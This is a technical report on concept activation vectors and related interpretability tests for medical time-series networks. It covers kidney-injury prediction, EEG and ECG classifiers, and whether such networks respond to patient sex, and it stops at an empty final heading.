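$$\text{CS} = 0.1 \times 0.6 + (-0.05) \times 0.8 = 0.02$$

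The concept is rising strongly, since 0.8 is close to the maximum, but it barely affects the output. Moving the activations another tenth of a unit along the CAV would raise the risk by only about 0.002.

The two numbers can differ so much because alignment depends only on what the layers up to this one have computed from the patient's record, while sensitivity also depends on what the later layers do with it. If the gradient were (0.5, 0.5), CS would be 0.7 and tCA would still be 0.8. CS can also be high for a patient with no infection, which would mean that signs of infection would raise the predicted risk if they appeared.

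Networks can encode properties that they don't use. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to tell whether a bar in a picture was vertical or horizontal. The bars were red or green at random, so colour was useless for the task. Linear classifiers could still read the colour from every layer with a perfect AUC. Changing only the colour of the bars moved the network's output by an average of 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1. Colour still had a significant standard TCAV score in two of the three layers, because the score doesn't depend on the size of the sensitivities.

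A second network, trained to recognise colour, did not retain orientation, which it did not need. The AUC for orientation fell from 0.59 in the first layer to 0.51, almost exactly chance, in the last. An unused property may therefore survive in a network's activations or disappear from them. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that in language models, too, classifiers can recover much more information from the internal layers than the next-word predictions contain.

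### An experiment with two planted waves

Nobody knows which concepts a network uses on real records, so Mincu and colleagues also built artificial data in which the answer is known. They started with 10,000 series of random noise, each with 100 time steps and ten features. Each of two concepts, $C_1$ and $C_2$, had a 50% chance of appearing in a series, starting at a random step. From then on, the concept added a sine wave of fixed frequency and amplitude to its five features. A single reading is weak evidence of such a wave, since noise can also produce a high or low value. The label $y_1$ switched from 0 to 1 when $C_1$ appeared, and a second label, $y_2$, did the same for $C_2$.

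A three-layer LSTM (a common type of recurrent network) learned to predict both labels at every step. On 1,000 test series, it had an accuracy of 95.3 per cent and an AUC of 0.93. For comparison, a model that always answered 0 would be right about 75 per cent of the time, because only about a quarter of the labels are 1.

For each concept and layer, the researchers built CAVs from 100 examples. The window started when the wave appeared and ended 25 steps later. They used only series on which the network was at least 80 per cent accurate, which favours the method. They tested the classifiers on held-out time steps and on every step of 500 further series. The table gives the range of balanced accuracy across the two concepts and three layers.

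| Strategy | Held-out steps (%) | All steps of new series (%) | Significant CAVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| End point | 85–95 | 83–93 | 6 of 6 |
| Window | 89–93 | 87–91 | 6 of 6 |
| Difference | 70–76 | 76–84 | 3 of 6 |

The paper's main text lists all three strategies as significant, but its supplement marks three of the difference CAVs as non-significant after correction for multiple tests. The extra noise in a difference may be part of the reason. With the other two strategies, accuracy fell only slightly on the new series, so the classifiers had learned something that holds outside the window. Mincu and colleagues caution that this may be because the data are simple, with a wave that looks the same from its first step to its last.

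They then lined up all the series so that the wave appeared at step 50, and measured alignment with a lag of 25 steps. The average tCA was negative before step 50 and rose sharply to positive values when the wave appeared. It is less clear why the score was negative rather than zero before the wave. Perhaps the network's output shifted further toward "no wave" as more plain noise came in, which would move the activations away from the concept.

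The test of influence used a single network that predicts both labels. The network has to encode both concepts, but only $C_1$ should affect its prediction of $y_1$, and only $C_2$ its prediction of $y_2$. As expected, the sensitivity of $y_2$ to $C_1$ stayed close to zero at every step, while its sensitivity to $C_2$ was low before step 50 and became positive when the wave appeared. For $y_1$, the roles were reversed. CS therefore distinguished a concept that affects the output from one that the network merely encodes, which classifier accuracy could not have done.

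The test was also easy in other respects. Each concept coincided exactly with one of the labels, so the network had learned to detect it during training, and a clear direction for it was to be expected. The two concepts were also independent and shared no features. In a hospital, infection, fever and antibiotics occur together, so their CAVs may point in similar directions. The researchers' code can generate series with overlapping concepts, but the experiment did not include any.

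### Steady concepts and extreme risks

The version of tCA that measures change cannot detect a concept that has stopped changing. In the two-unit example, suppose the activations stay at (1, 1) for another day. The plain alignment remains at 0.99 because the concept is still there, but the change is now zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. Real activations always drift a little, so the computer will return a number, but it reflects the direction of the drift. A patient who has had an infection for three days may have the same score as one who never had it. In the wave experiment, the lag was 25 steps, so from about step 75 both ends of the comparison contained the wave.

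Dividing by the length of the change also makes tCA independent of how large the change was. A tiny movement straight along the CAV scores 1, and so does a large one. An analyst can avoid misreading either case by also reporting the plain alignment and the size of the change.

CS shares a weakness of the plain gradient: it shrinks when the predicted risk is close to 0 or 1. The network's last step converts an unbounded number $z$, called the logit, into a risk $p$ with the S-shaped sigmoid function. By the chain rule,

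$$\text{CS}_C = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial v_C}$$

If moving one unit along the CAV always raises the logit by 2, CS is 0.5 when the risk is 0.5 but only about 0.02 when the risk is 0.99. Kim and colleagues avoided this shrinkage by taking the derivative of the logit. Mincu and colleagues took the derivative of the risk instead, which has the advantage of giving CS in units a doctor can understand.

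The shrinkage is also a simpler explanation for the low sensitivity before step 50 in the wave experiment. Before the wave appears, an accurate network predicts a value near 0, where the sigmoid is almost flat. The researchers took the low sensitivity as a sign that the concept was absent, although they also state that CS cannot show whether a concept is present. They note that CS mainly highlights transitions in the predictions, and they suggest using both scores when an alarm goes off, for example when the risk crosses a threshold.

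Schrouff and colleagues proposed a remedy, integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS), which applies integrated gradients to a concept. It follows a straight path from baseline activations $a'$ to the real activations $a$, and multiplies the distance covered along the CAV by the average sensitivity on the way:

$$\text{ICS}_C = (a - a') \cdot v_C \int_0^1 \nabla h_l\bigl(a' + \alpha(a - a')\bigr) \cdot v_C \, d\alpha$$

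If the baseline is the patient's own activations with some of the concept taken away, $a' = a - \lambda v_C$, the integral reduces to a subtraction:

$$\text{ICS}_C = h_l(a) - h_l(a - \lambda v_C)$$

This is occlusion applied to a concept instead of an input. In the example with a risk of 0.99, if each unit along the CAV still adds 2 to the logit, removing three units lowers the logit from 4.6 to −1.4 and the risk to 0.20. ICS is therefore 0.79, compared with a CS of 0.02. In the network that recognises the orientation of bars, ICS was close to zero for colour and close to plus or minus 50 percentage points for orientation, as it should be. But the analyst has to choose $\lambda$. A very small value makes every concept look unimportant, and a very large one makes almost any direction look relevant.

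CS also describes a single instant, so it cannot explain why the risk changed since yesterday. In the two-unit example, if the gradient was the same throughout the day, the move from (1, 0) to (1, 1) lowered the risk by 0.05, even though CS was positive and the concept rose. The rise in the concept added 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 to the risk, and the other changes in the activations lowered it by 0.066.

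The figure of 0.016 comes from the ICS formula with yesterday's activations as the baseline. This calculation is close to what Mincu and colleagues suggest for future work, which is to extend CS with temporal integrated gradients. *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (2019) introduced that method to explain changes in risk through inputs. It picks out three recent laboratory values behind a rise in a patient's predicted risk of death, with a precision above 0.5. In a network with several recurrent layers, a version for concepts would also have to account for the later layers' own memories. An infection that entered those memories yesterday can still raise the risk today, but the gradient at today's activations in an earlier layer does not include that effect.

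### Changing the activations to test influence

Sensitivity predicts how the output would change if the activations moved slightly. A more direct test is to move them and look at the output. Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024) did this in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, using large pretrained transformers that forecast series or fill in gaps. These transformers process a series as a row of short pieces instead of carrying a summary forward from step to step.

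The researchers generated artificial series with trends and waves and trained linear classifiers on the activations for each piece in each layer. They measured how well two patterns separate by comparing the distance between the group means $\mu$ with the variances $\sigma^2$ within the groups:

$$\text{LDR} = \frac{(\mu_s - \mu_c)^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_c^2}$$

In the model MOMENT, the activations for the first and last pieces of a series were enough to tell whether it was rising or falling, but detecting a wave required the whole series. No particular place was found where the model distinguished large waves from small ones, possibly because it rescales every series before processing it.

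To test influence, they subtracted the median activations for one pattern from those for another, which gave a direction $S_i$ for each layer $i$. They then gave the model a flat series and added the direction to its activations:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \lambda S_i$$

Here $h_i$ stands for the activations of layer $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the change. The direction for a rising trend made the output for the flat series rise, the direction for a wave made it oscillate, and a mixture of the two did both. The same procedure turned recordings of normal heartbeats into series that counted as abnormal. The procedure worked only when it changed the activations for every piece of the series, not just one. The right value of $\lambda$ ranged from about 0.1 for the model Chronos to 1 for MOMENT.

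These results show that the directions can cause a trend or a wave in the output, which is stronger evidence of influence than a gradient. The models may still not rely on the same directions when they forecast an ordinary rising series, because pushing every layer at once may produce activations that no real series would. One way to test this would be to remove the trend direction while a model processes a rising series and see whether the forecast becomes flat.

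Mixing directions works only if the activations for a combined pattern are roughly the sum of the activations for its parts. *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) tested this for pairs of patterns and found that it held for most. The clearest exception was a repeating pattern combined with a sudden jump in level, where the activations were far from the sum. A CAV built from examples of one pattern alone could therefore point the wrong way when another kind of change occurs at the same time, as often happens in hospital patients.

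## What have concept tests shown on medical records and brain recordings that feature rankings did not?

Mincu and colleagues applied concept tests and feature rankings to the same network, which predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, so the two methods can be compared directly. The records cover 47,296 adults and come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays. About 32,000 of the network's 70,770 features are numbers, such as heart rate. The rest are yes-or-no entries, many of which only record that somebody took a measurement.

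On unseen patients, the network had an AUC of 0.80. Its area under the precision-recall curve, a stricter measure for rare events, was 0.49 according to the paper's main text and 0.45 according to its supplement. A network with these scores misses injuries or raises false alarms fairly often, and may not have learned every risk factor that the concepts describe.

### Kidney injury, painkillers and antibiotics

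The kidney-injury concept is deliberately circular because kidney injury is the event the network predicts. If the method failed on this concept, nobody could trust it with a subtler one.

The painkiller concept covers non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs such as naproxen but excludes aspirin, which many patients take in low doses. The records show that patients received the drug before their kidney injury, not that the drug caused it.

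The antibiotics concept has the same design, with kidney injury in both groups. It stands in for bacterial infection and therefore for sepsis, a known risk factor for kidney injury. The main text mentions 18 antimicrobial drugs, while the supplement lists 36, in two columns of 18. The drugs are a loose stand-in for infection because doctors often give cefazolin before surgery to prevent one, and vancomycin and gentamicin can themselves damage the kidneys. A CAV built from these patients could reflect an infection, an operation or a side effect.

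The table shows how often classifiers recognised held-out examples from the last 24 hours of each patient's window. Chance is 50 per cent, and all nine classifiers passed the permutation test.

| Concept | First layer (%) | Second layer (%) | Third layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | 88.5 | 82.0 | 76.2 |
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers | 79.6 | 66.5 | 60.3 |
| Antibiotics | 61.0 | 64.8 | 63.4 |

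For kidney injury, the other measures also matched expectations. Alignment was higher in the injured patients than in the controls, and it increased over the 48 hours before the injury. In one patient, alignment and predicted risk both began to rise about 48 hours before the injury reached stage 2. Conceptual sensitivity was positive for all the samples and times the researchers examined. These results support the method but show nothing new about the network.

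The painkiller result is weak. The classifiers were only about 55 to 65 per cent accurate when run on all the hours of other patients' stays. Alignment was slightly higher just before the injury than when patients received the drug, but it was similar in controls close to their own injuries. The concept had a small and unclear influence on the predicted risk. Mincu and colleagues suggest that the CAV may not represent the drugs' effect properly, or that the network may hardly use it. One false alarm looks more suggestive, although a single case is not conclusive. The patient's alignment rose when the drug was given, just as the network wrongly predicted an injury.

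The antibiotics result falls in between. The classifiers were moderately accurate, with AUCs of 0.69 to 0.73, but their accuracy did not drop in the later layers as it did for painkillers. Alignment was higher at the time of the injury than at the start of the window, and the concept influenced the predicted risk.

### What the rankings contained

Mincu and colleagues also ranked the network's inputs by occlusion and by the size of the gradient, averaged over patients and hours. These were the top five of the 15 features in each list:

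| Rank | Occlusion | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bair Hugger, a warming blanket | Nephrocaps, a vitamin capsule for kidney patients |
| 2 | Nitric oxide concentration | Sulfamethoxazole/trimethoprim, an antibiotic |
| 3 | Nitric oxide tank pressure | An unnamed field from the admission record |
| 4 | Presence of a urea nitrogen test | Creatinine value |
| 5 | Dialysis catheter | Nafcillin, an antibiotic |

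The printed occlusion and gradient lists share no exact feature, although according to the paper's text they have two items in common, urea nitrogen and creatinine, which are both blood tests of kidney function. Urea nitrogen appears twice in the occlusion list but not in the gradient list. Creatinine is in both, but the occlusion list has the presence of a creatinine test and the gradient list has its value.

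Many of the items are signs that a patient already has kidney trouble. The occlusion list includes three entries about dialysis, and the gradient list includes a blood thinner used during dialysis. Even creatinine is of limited use to a doctor looking for something to treat, since a rise in creatinine is how doctors diagnose kidney injury. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* reviews models for sepsis in intensive care. It found explanations in 64 studies, mostly SHAP scores and other feature rankings, and similarly warns that a highly ranked drug dose or blood value may only reflect how ill the patient is.

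Some of the stranger items in the occlusion list may be there because the data mix numbers with yes-or-no entries. Fourteen of the list's 15 items record only that something was present. Occluding such an item switches it from yes to no, while occluding a heart rate that is already close to average changes almost nothing. The researchers also computed scores for a given hour only for features with an entry in that hour, so a rare item, such as an allergy to thiazide drugs, may have ranked highly because of a few patients. They caution that nobody has thoroughly studied how occlusion and gradients behave on sparse data that mix the two types. They consider both feature and concept attributions potentially useful and do not recommend one over the other.

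The gradient list does contain a hint of infection. The paper points out nafcillin, which belongs to the antibiotics concept, as does the second-ranked drug. But a reader would have to notice these two drugs among 15 items and guess what they have in common. The concept test measures the joint influence of all the listed antibiotics on the risk.

### One patient on antibiotics

The researchers also followed one patient from the start of antibiotics to the kidney injury. The predicted risk was low when the antibiotics began. The ten features with the highest occlusion scores at that hour included urine output, potassium chloride and a stool softener, but no antibiotic. The list also included an entry for a neonatal syringe, although every patient in the study was an adult.

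The ten features ranked highest by the gradient included vancomycin, heart rate and breathing rate. A doctor could well suspect an infection from these three. But the list also included a sedative, two laxatives and an entry about safety measures for the family.

Alignment with the antibiotics concept rose as the kidney injury approached, not when the drug was given. Mincu and colleagues conclude that alignment scores do not work as "feature detectors". Alignment rose late partly because the CAV's training examples came from the last 24 hours before the injury, regardless of when the antibiotics had started. The CAV therefore points towards the condition of treated patients who are about to develop kidney injury, and a patient who has just received a first dose may not be in that condition yet. The alignment score also compares the activations with those of 24 hours earlier, so it rises slowly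 when a condition develops slowly.

A less favourable explanation is that alignment partly follows the predicted risk. The researchers did not match the two groups on the stage of the kidney injury. If patients on antibiotics had more severe injuries, the CAV would partly point towards severe injury, and alignment would rise before an injury with or without an infection. The painkiller controls, whose alignment rose without the drug, fit this explanation. Comparing infected patients who have healthy kidneys with uninfected patients who have kidney injury would help to separate the two explanations.

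For this patient, the gradient gave an earlier clue to the infection than the concept did. The concept test was more informative about the whole group. It showed that the network's activations differ between treated and untreated patients and that this difference affects the predicted risk.

### Epileptic discharges in brain recordings

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. With 19 electrodes each taking 256 readings per second, one minute of EEG contains nearly 300,000 voltages. Neurologists look for patterns in these voltages, such as the sharp spikes and repeated discharges typical of epilepsy, because a single voltage means very little.

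Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model*, tested a network based on BENDR, a model other researchers had pretrained on unlabelled EEGs. Despite the title, the version they tested omits BENDR's transformer and keeps only its earlier layers, followed by a small classifier. They trained it to detect seizures, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 73 per cent. Brenner, Knispel and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based AI interpretability in physiological time-series data*, trained a different network to distinguish normal from abnormal EEGs, which it did with 85 per cent accuracy.

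Both teams took concept examples from a public collection in which specialists had marked three epileptic patterns: spikes, repeated discharges in one region, and repeated discharges across most of the brain. The collection also has labels for eye movements, technical artefacts and ordinary background activity, which the teams used as concepts that should matter less.

In the seizure network, both kinds of repeated discharge had a significant positive influence in nearly all five layers tested, while spikes had a significant positive influence only in the first. In Brenner and colleagues' network, all three epileptic patterns were significant in all four layers tested. Eye movements, artefacts and background had no significant influence in the earlier layers but had some high scores in the later layers, where the classifiers behind the CAVs were less accurate. The result for spikes also held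 with examples from 45 patients at the team's own hospital in Aachen.

Madsen and colleagues used examples from 60-second windows, which can contain several kinds of event. Brenner and colleagues used only the stretch in which the event occurred, but compared it with random recordings that lasted a full minute, so their classifiers could have learned to recognise short examples instead of spikes. When they compared the events with one another instead, the three epileptic patterns were still significant in every layer, which makes this less likely.

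### Brain waves and brain regions

Brenner and colleagues also built concepts from brain waves of different frequencies. They made one set of examples by filtering real EEGs and another by simulating waves. In both sets, only the two slowest bands, delta (1–3 Hz) and theta (4–7 Hz), significantly influenced the "abnormal" output. When they compared the bands with one another, only theta remained significant. Theta waves are normal in drowsy people but can be a sign of disease in people who are awake.

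In an earlier study, the group had given a network the strength of each frequency band as inputs, and a feature attribution had already shown that theta was important. That network was 81 per cent accurate, compared with 85 per cent for the newer one, which receives the raw voltages and has no input for theta. The concept test could still look for theta waves in the newer network, though it discovered nothing new about them. Brenner and colleagues also tried concepts for age and sex, but the classifiers for these concepts were so inaccurate that the scores mean little.

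Brain regions pose a similar problem, because each electrode picks up activity from many places at once. Madsen and colleagues used a standard method to estimate where in the brain the activity came from. For each four-second window, they calculated how far the power $P_a$ in each area $a$ was from its average for that recording:

$$d_a = \frac{|P_a - \mu_a|}{\sigma_a}$$

Here $\mu_a$ is the average power and $\sigma_a$ is its standard deviation. The team used the window as an example of the area with the largest $d_a$. They did this separately for each frequency band, with 23 areas in each half of the brain.

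They applied these concepts to a network that distinguishes left from right fist movements with 83 per cent balanced accuracy. Unusual activity between 8 and 12 Hz in the right motor and sensory areas had a positive influence on "left fist" in all five layers. The same activity in the left motor and sensory areas had a negative influence or none. This agrees with anatomy, since the right half of the brain controls the left hand. Activity in the primary visual cortex had no significant influence on either side.

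The choice of rule partly determined this result, because the team tried several rules for assigning windows to areas and picked this one after checking which revealed left–right differences in the same movement recordings. The rule also ignores whether activity rose or fell, although movement normally reduces activity in this frequency range. The team did not compute feature attributions, so nobody knows whether the electrode above the right motor cortex would have stood out in a simple ranking.

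### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) tested commercial software that detects a weakly pumping heart from an ECG. The software had an AUC of 0.92 in 681 patients. The researchers used nine ECG diagnoses associated with heart failure as concepts and found that all nine influenced the output. Left bundle branch block, which doctors recognise partly by the width of the QRS complex, had a TCAV score of 0.984.

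The study would be more convincing if it had included diagnoses with no expected link to heart failure. The researchers, several of whom work for the software's maker, chose all nine diagnoses for their known links to it. They report that random concepts had little importance in the first and last of the network's four blocks, but it is unclear whether the same holds for the two middle blocks. They also tested only one trained network, as *Can We Trust Concept Based ECG Explanations* points out.

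*ExECG* (Jang and Jo, 2026) applied both feature attributions and concept tests to a network that detects atrial fibrillation, and the feature attributions were more informative. Only they suggested which part of the heartbeat the network might be using. On an example ECG, four of six attribution methods highlighted the region of the P-wave, which is often missing in this condition, while the other two highlighted other regions. The concept "atrial fibrillation" had a high TCAV score in every layer, while "slow heartbeat" and "abnormal T-wave" stayed near 0.5. These scores are reassuring, but the test is as circular as the kidney-injury check.

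The most extensive test is *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026), which covers three large pretrained EEG models and five tasks, including sleep staging and the detection of depression and stress. It uses 63 measurements that EEG specialists already calculate, such as the power in a frequency band or the synchrony between electrodes. In this report's terms, these are concepts defined by a rule rather than by collected examples. There were 945 combinations of model, task and measurement to test.

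For each combination, they trained a linear model to predict the measurement from the activations. They then found the directions in the activations $h$ that vary together with the measurement and removed them:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h - \mu_h)\,\Pi$$

Here $\mu_h$ is the average activation and $\Pi$ projects onto those directions. The rest of the network ran as usual. The researchers counted a measurement as used if removing it made the predictions significantly worse, and did so more than removing random directions.

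The models encoded the measurement in 89.6 per cent of the combinations but used it in only 68.6 per cent. In 21.1 per cent, they encoded it but did not detectably use it. Testing with a classifier alone would therefore have overstated what the models rely on. Removing a measurement sometimes had a large effect. In the model CBraMod, removing a typical frequency measurement lowered the sleep-staging score by 0.30 from 0.78.

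The comparison with random directions is a fairly easy test to pass, because a random direction usually carries little of the variation in the activations. Removing one measurement can also remove others correlated with it. Grouping closely related measurements gave much the same overall effects, but that does not show which member of a group a model uses.

Models with similar accuracy also differed in what they appeared to use. On stress detection, CSBrain had an AUC of 0.79 and used six of the 63 measurements by this criterion, while LaBraM had an AUC of 0.80 and used 29. Some of this gap may be due to chance, since a measurement with a small effect can fall on either side of the significance threshold.

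## Can an explanation detect an effect of sex when sex is not an input?

The kidney network that Mincu and colleagues studied never received the patient's sex. A feature attribution for that network scores only its inputs, so it has no score for sex. A better attribution method would not fill the gap. Occlusion, gradients and Shapley values all work by changing an input, and here there is no input to change. (Some researchers have extended Shapley values to variables outside the model, but the standard versions score only inputs.)

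An analyst can use a concept activation vector (CAV) to look for an effect of sex even when sex is not an input, because examples define the CAV. The analyst needs to know the sex of the patients in the two example groups, but the network doesn't need it as an input. Mincu and colleagues note that a concept can stand for something that is not among the model's features, while feature attributions are tied to those features.

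An explanation can detect an effect of sex only if other inputs carry information about sex, and they usually do. Creatinine is one example. *Quantifying Health Inequalities Induced by Data and AI Models* (2022) gives a normal range of 0.74 to 1.35 mg/dL for men and 0.59 to 1.04 for women, so a low reading is weak evidence that the patient is a woman. Height, weight and haemoglobin provide similar evidence, and an order for a prostate drug indicates sex almost as reliably as a recorded label.

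Feature attributions score the proxies for sex, such as creatinine. But creatinine also measures kidney function, and its score does not separate information about sex from information about the kidneys. An analyst could compare the average scores for women and men, but any difference would be hard to interpret. Women and men have different readings, and different readings get different scores even from a model that treats both sexes alike.

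### Four claims about sex

People who say that a model "uses sex" may mean any of four things, and each calls for its own evidence.

| Claim | Test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The network encodes sex | Train a classifier to predict sex from the activations | Whether the output depends on it |
| The output responds to the direction for sex | Measure conceptual sensitivity, or remove the direction and run the network again | Whether the direction stands for sex or for something that goes with it |
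| Outputs or errors differ by sex | Compare predictions and outcomes for women and men | How the difference arises |
| Sex causes the difference | Compare what would happen if only the patient's sex were different | Depends on assumptions about what sex changes |

A simple model shows why the claims need separating. Suppose one layer has a single unit, its activation is the latest creatinine reading, and the predicted risk rises with that reading. Women have lower readings on average, so the CAV for "female" points towards lower readings. Moving the activation in that direction lowers the predicted risk for every patient, so the TCAV score is 0.

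The model gives a woman and a man with the same creatinine reading exactly the same risk, though an auditor might conclude that it lowers its estimates for women. Because of creatinine, the model encodes sex to some extent, its output responds to the direction for sex, and its average output differs between the sexes.

The model could also be less accurate for women. A reading of 1.1 is normal for a man but above the normal range for a woman, yet the model treats both patients as equally healthy. A more complex network might infer sex from height and haemoglobin and adjust for it. That network would respond to sex in a stronger sense but might well be better for women, so a response to sex is not in itself a fault.

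### The test on the kidney network

Mincu and colleagues tested whether sex affected their network's predictions because of concerns about an earlier kidney model, which DeepMind, Google's AI company, had developed with the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women* quotes the original study as reporting that women made up only 6.38 per cent of the patients and that the model performed worse for them. Mincu and colleagues used the same architecture on different data, the MIMIC-III records.

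Their concept group consisted of women's admissions and their control group of men's. Each group had 500 examples and, as with the painkiller concept, every admission led to a kidney injury. They tried three time windows: the last 12 hours before the injury, the last 24 hours, and the whole period from admission to injury. With three layers and three windows, they trained nine sets of classifiers, and none did significantly better than classifiers trained on shuffled labels.

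The paper reports the results twice, with different numbers.

| | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (%) | 47.3–59.1 | 48.9–52.0 |
| p-value for accuracy | 0.19 | 0.16 or higher |
| AUC | 0.45–0.62 | 0.48–0.52 |
| p-value for AUC | 0.18 | 0.21 or higher |

Both versions are negative, but the appendix describes classifiers that did no better than chance, while the main text gives a range that reaches 59.1 per cent. That is close to the 60.3 per cent that counted as significant for painkillers in the network's third layer. Mincu and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

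Without a significant CAV, there was no direction along which to measure sensitivity. The experiment therefore did not answer its original question of whether sex influences the predictions.

### What the null result leaves open

Mincu and colleagues suggest that the features related to kidney injury may not differ much between the sexes in these data, or that the network may not encode sex when it predicts kidney injury. They also warn that the cause could be technical, since the patients may have been too varied or the time windows may have missed the hours in which women's and men's records differ. They conclude that a non-significant CAV does not show that a model ignores the concept.

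The sample may also have included fewer patients than examples. The painkiller concept had 480 examples for the last 24 hours, but these apparently came from only about 65 patients, because each patient supplied several hours. At ten hours per patient, 500 examples could come from only 50 women.

The test also included only patients who were about to develop a kidney injury. By then, changes in their blood tests may have masked the smaller differences between women and men. The network might still encode sex in healthy patients, who account for most of its predictions.

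The classifiers were also linear. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), a small neural network detected patients' race in the activations of some image models where a linear classifier failed.

Still, if a network's last layer held no linear information about sex, that would often rule out a difference in the average logit, the number behind the predicted risk, between women and men, at least among the patients and hours in the test. In many networks, the logit is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if two groups have the same average activations, any weighted sum of those activations also has the same average in both groups. The network could still make more errors for one sex, or respond to sex in opposite ways in different patients. Failing to find linear information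 in a small sample is also much weaker evidence than proving that there is none.

Mincu and colleagues also compared the network's performance for women and men. The AUC was 0.862 for women and 0.845 for men, and the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.595 for women and 0.581 for men. They saw no striking imbalance, and if anything the network did slightly better for women.

These figures are odd because they are all higher than the network's overall scores of 0.798 and 0.491. An AUC is the share of pairs of one positive and one negative case in which the positive case gets the higher predicted risk. The overall AUC includes pairs of one woman and one man, which the subgroup figures leave out. If women were about half of the patients, the network would have to rank only about 74 per cent of these mixed pairs correctly to bring the overall AUC down to 0.798. That would require a large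 difference between the risks it predicts for women and for men. The subgroup figures more likely come from a different set of patients or a different version of the network, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to confirm this.

Even without this puzzle, similar AUCs would not show that the network treats the sexes alike. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compares chest X-ray models on several image collections. In one collection, MIMIC-CXR, none of 117 models had a significant sex difference in AUC, but 93 had a significant sex difference in false-positive rate. The AUC for each sex depends only on how a model ranks patients of that sex. If the model gives one sex uniformly higher risks, the ranking within that sex stays the same, but more of its healthy patients cross the alarm threshold. Mincu and colleagues did not report false-positive rates by sex.

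### A positive result on heart recordings

Wagner and colleagues found an effect of sex even though their networks receive only 2.5 seconds of a twelve-lead ECG. The networks output a probability for each of 23 diagnostic categories. The researchers tested two designs, the small, shallow LeNet and the much deeper XResNet, which are almost equally accurate on this task. Besides the cardiologists' rules, the concepts included "female" and "over 75", taken from the patient information that accompanies each recording.

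One CAV from one network can be a fluke, so Wagner and colleagues trained each design ten times from different random starting weights and fitted ten CAVs for each trained network, drawing new controls every time. That gave 100 TCAV scores for each combination of design, layer, concept and diagnosis. They counted an effect as consistent if it met three conditions:

- The linear classifier behind the CAV was more than 70 per cent accurate.
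- The middle half of the 100 scores spanned less than 0.25.
- That middle half did not include 0.5, the value for no consistent influence.

The accuracy condition is stricter than anything Mincu and colleagues required, and it would have excluded their antibiotics concept in every layer. The condition about 0.5 is fairly lenient, because up to a quarter of the scores can fall on the other side of 0.5. The published chart covers 300 combinations (five concepts, five diagnoses, six layers and two designs), and the researchers did not correct for making that many comparisons.

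The table shows the reported effects. A plus means that the concept raised the probability of the diagnosis, a minus that it lowered it, and a dash that no consistent effect was reported. Most of the effects appear in only some layers. The age effects appear in only one layer of LeNet and two layers of XResNet.

| Diagnosis | Female, LeNet | Female, XResNet | Over 75, LeNet | Over 75, XResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
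| Normal ECG | + | + | − | – |
| Enlarged left ventricle | − | – | + | + |
| Left bundle branch block | – | + | – | + |
| Past heart attack, lower wall | − | – | + | + |
| Past heart attack, front wall | + | – | + | + |

The age results are what a doctor would expect, since heart disease becomes more common with age. For sex, the only shared effect is that "female" makes both designs more likely to predict a normal ECG. LeNet shows other effects, including a strong negative one on predictions of heart attacks in the lower wall, and XResNet shows one other, but none of these appears in both. Two networks with nearly the same accuracy can therefore respond differently to the same attribute, so we can learn little about one by auditing the other.

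### Sex or the diagnosis?

Wagner and colleagues attribute these effects at least partly to differences in prevalence. In their dataset, the share of ECGs labelled normal differs between women and men, as do the shares for several diseases. A network that can tell a woman's ECG from a man's can use these differences to improve its predictions.

The same fact also supports a less interesting explanation, because the researchers drew the controls at random from recordings without the concept and did not match them on diagnosis. If women's ECGs are more often normal, the "female" examples contain more normal ECGs than the controls do, and the CAV points partly towards "normal". Moving along it would then raise the predicted probability of a normal ECG even in a network that could not distinguish women's ECGs from men's.

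He and colleagues provide a way to estimate how far this explanation can go. They call it imputation when someone infers an attribute from the diagnosis alone. Let $\beta$ be the share of women with a normal ECG minus the share of men with one. The best AUC for guessing a patient's sex from that diagnosis is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{|\beta|}{2}$$

For groups of equal size, this is also the best accuracy. If 50 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men had normal ECGs, the diagnosis would identify sex correctly only 55 per cent of the time. Reaching the 70 per cent that Wagner and colleagues required would take a gap of 40 percentage points, such as 70 against 30 per cent. Several diagnoses combined could do somewhat better, but the networks probably encode sex in other ways as well. This is plausible because earlier studies trained networks to predict a patient's sex directly from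 an ECG. Even so, the CAV may reflect diagnosis as well as sex.

The result for heart attacks in the front wall of the heart may reflect the doctors' labels. Wagner and colleagues grouped ECGs with one such diagnosis by their attribution maps and found two clusters. One contained milder cases and, for LeNet, was 69 per cent female, compared with 53 per cent for the diagnosis overall. LeNet gave these ECGs an average 0.41 probability of being normal. The researchers examined ten of the women's recordings in detail and found that all ten would count as normal variants by modern standards, although they counted as heart attacks under the standards in use when doctors labelled the collection. Here, "female" may raise the probability of a heart attack because the network learned from diagnoses that were wrong more often for women.

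Comparing women and men who have the same diagnosis would help distinguish the two explanations. In a study of chest X-rays, He and colleagues took activations that predict a collapsed lung and removed the direction that carried information about whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. Across all patients, a classifier then detected the tube less well than the diagnosis alone would have. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the classifier could still detect it. Mixing diagnoses can therefore hide an attribute as well as exaggerate it.

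Mincu and colleagues' comparison was already of this stricter kind, since everyone in it developed a kidney injury. This may be one reason they found no effect and Wagner and colleagues found one. Another is that an ECG records the body directly, whereas a hospital record consists largely of what the staff measured and ordered.

### Comparing errors for women and men

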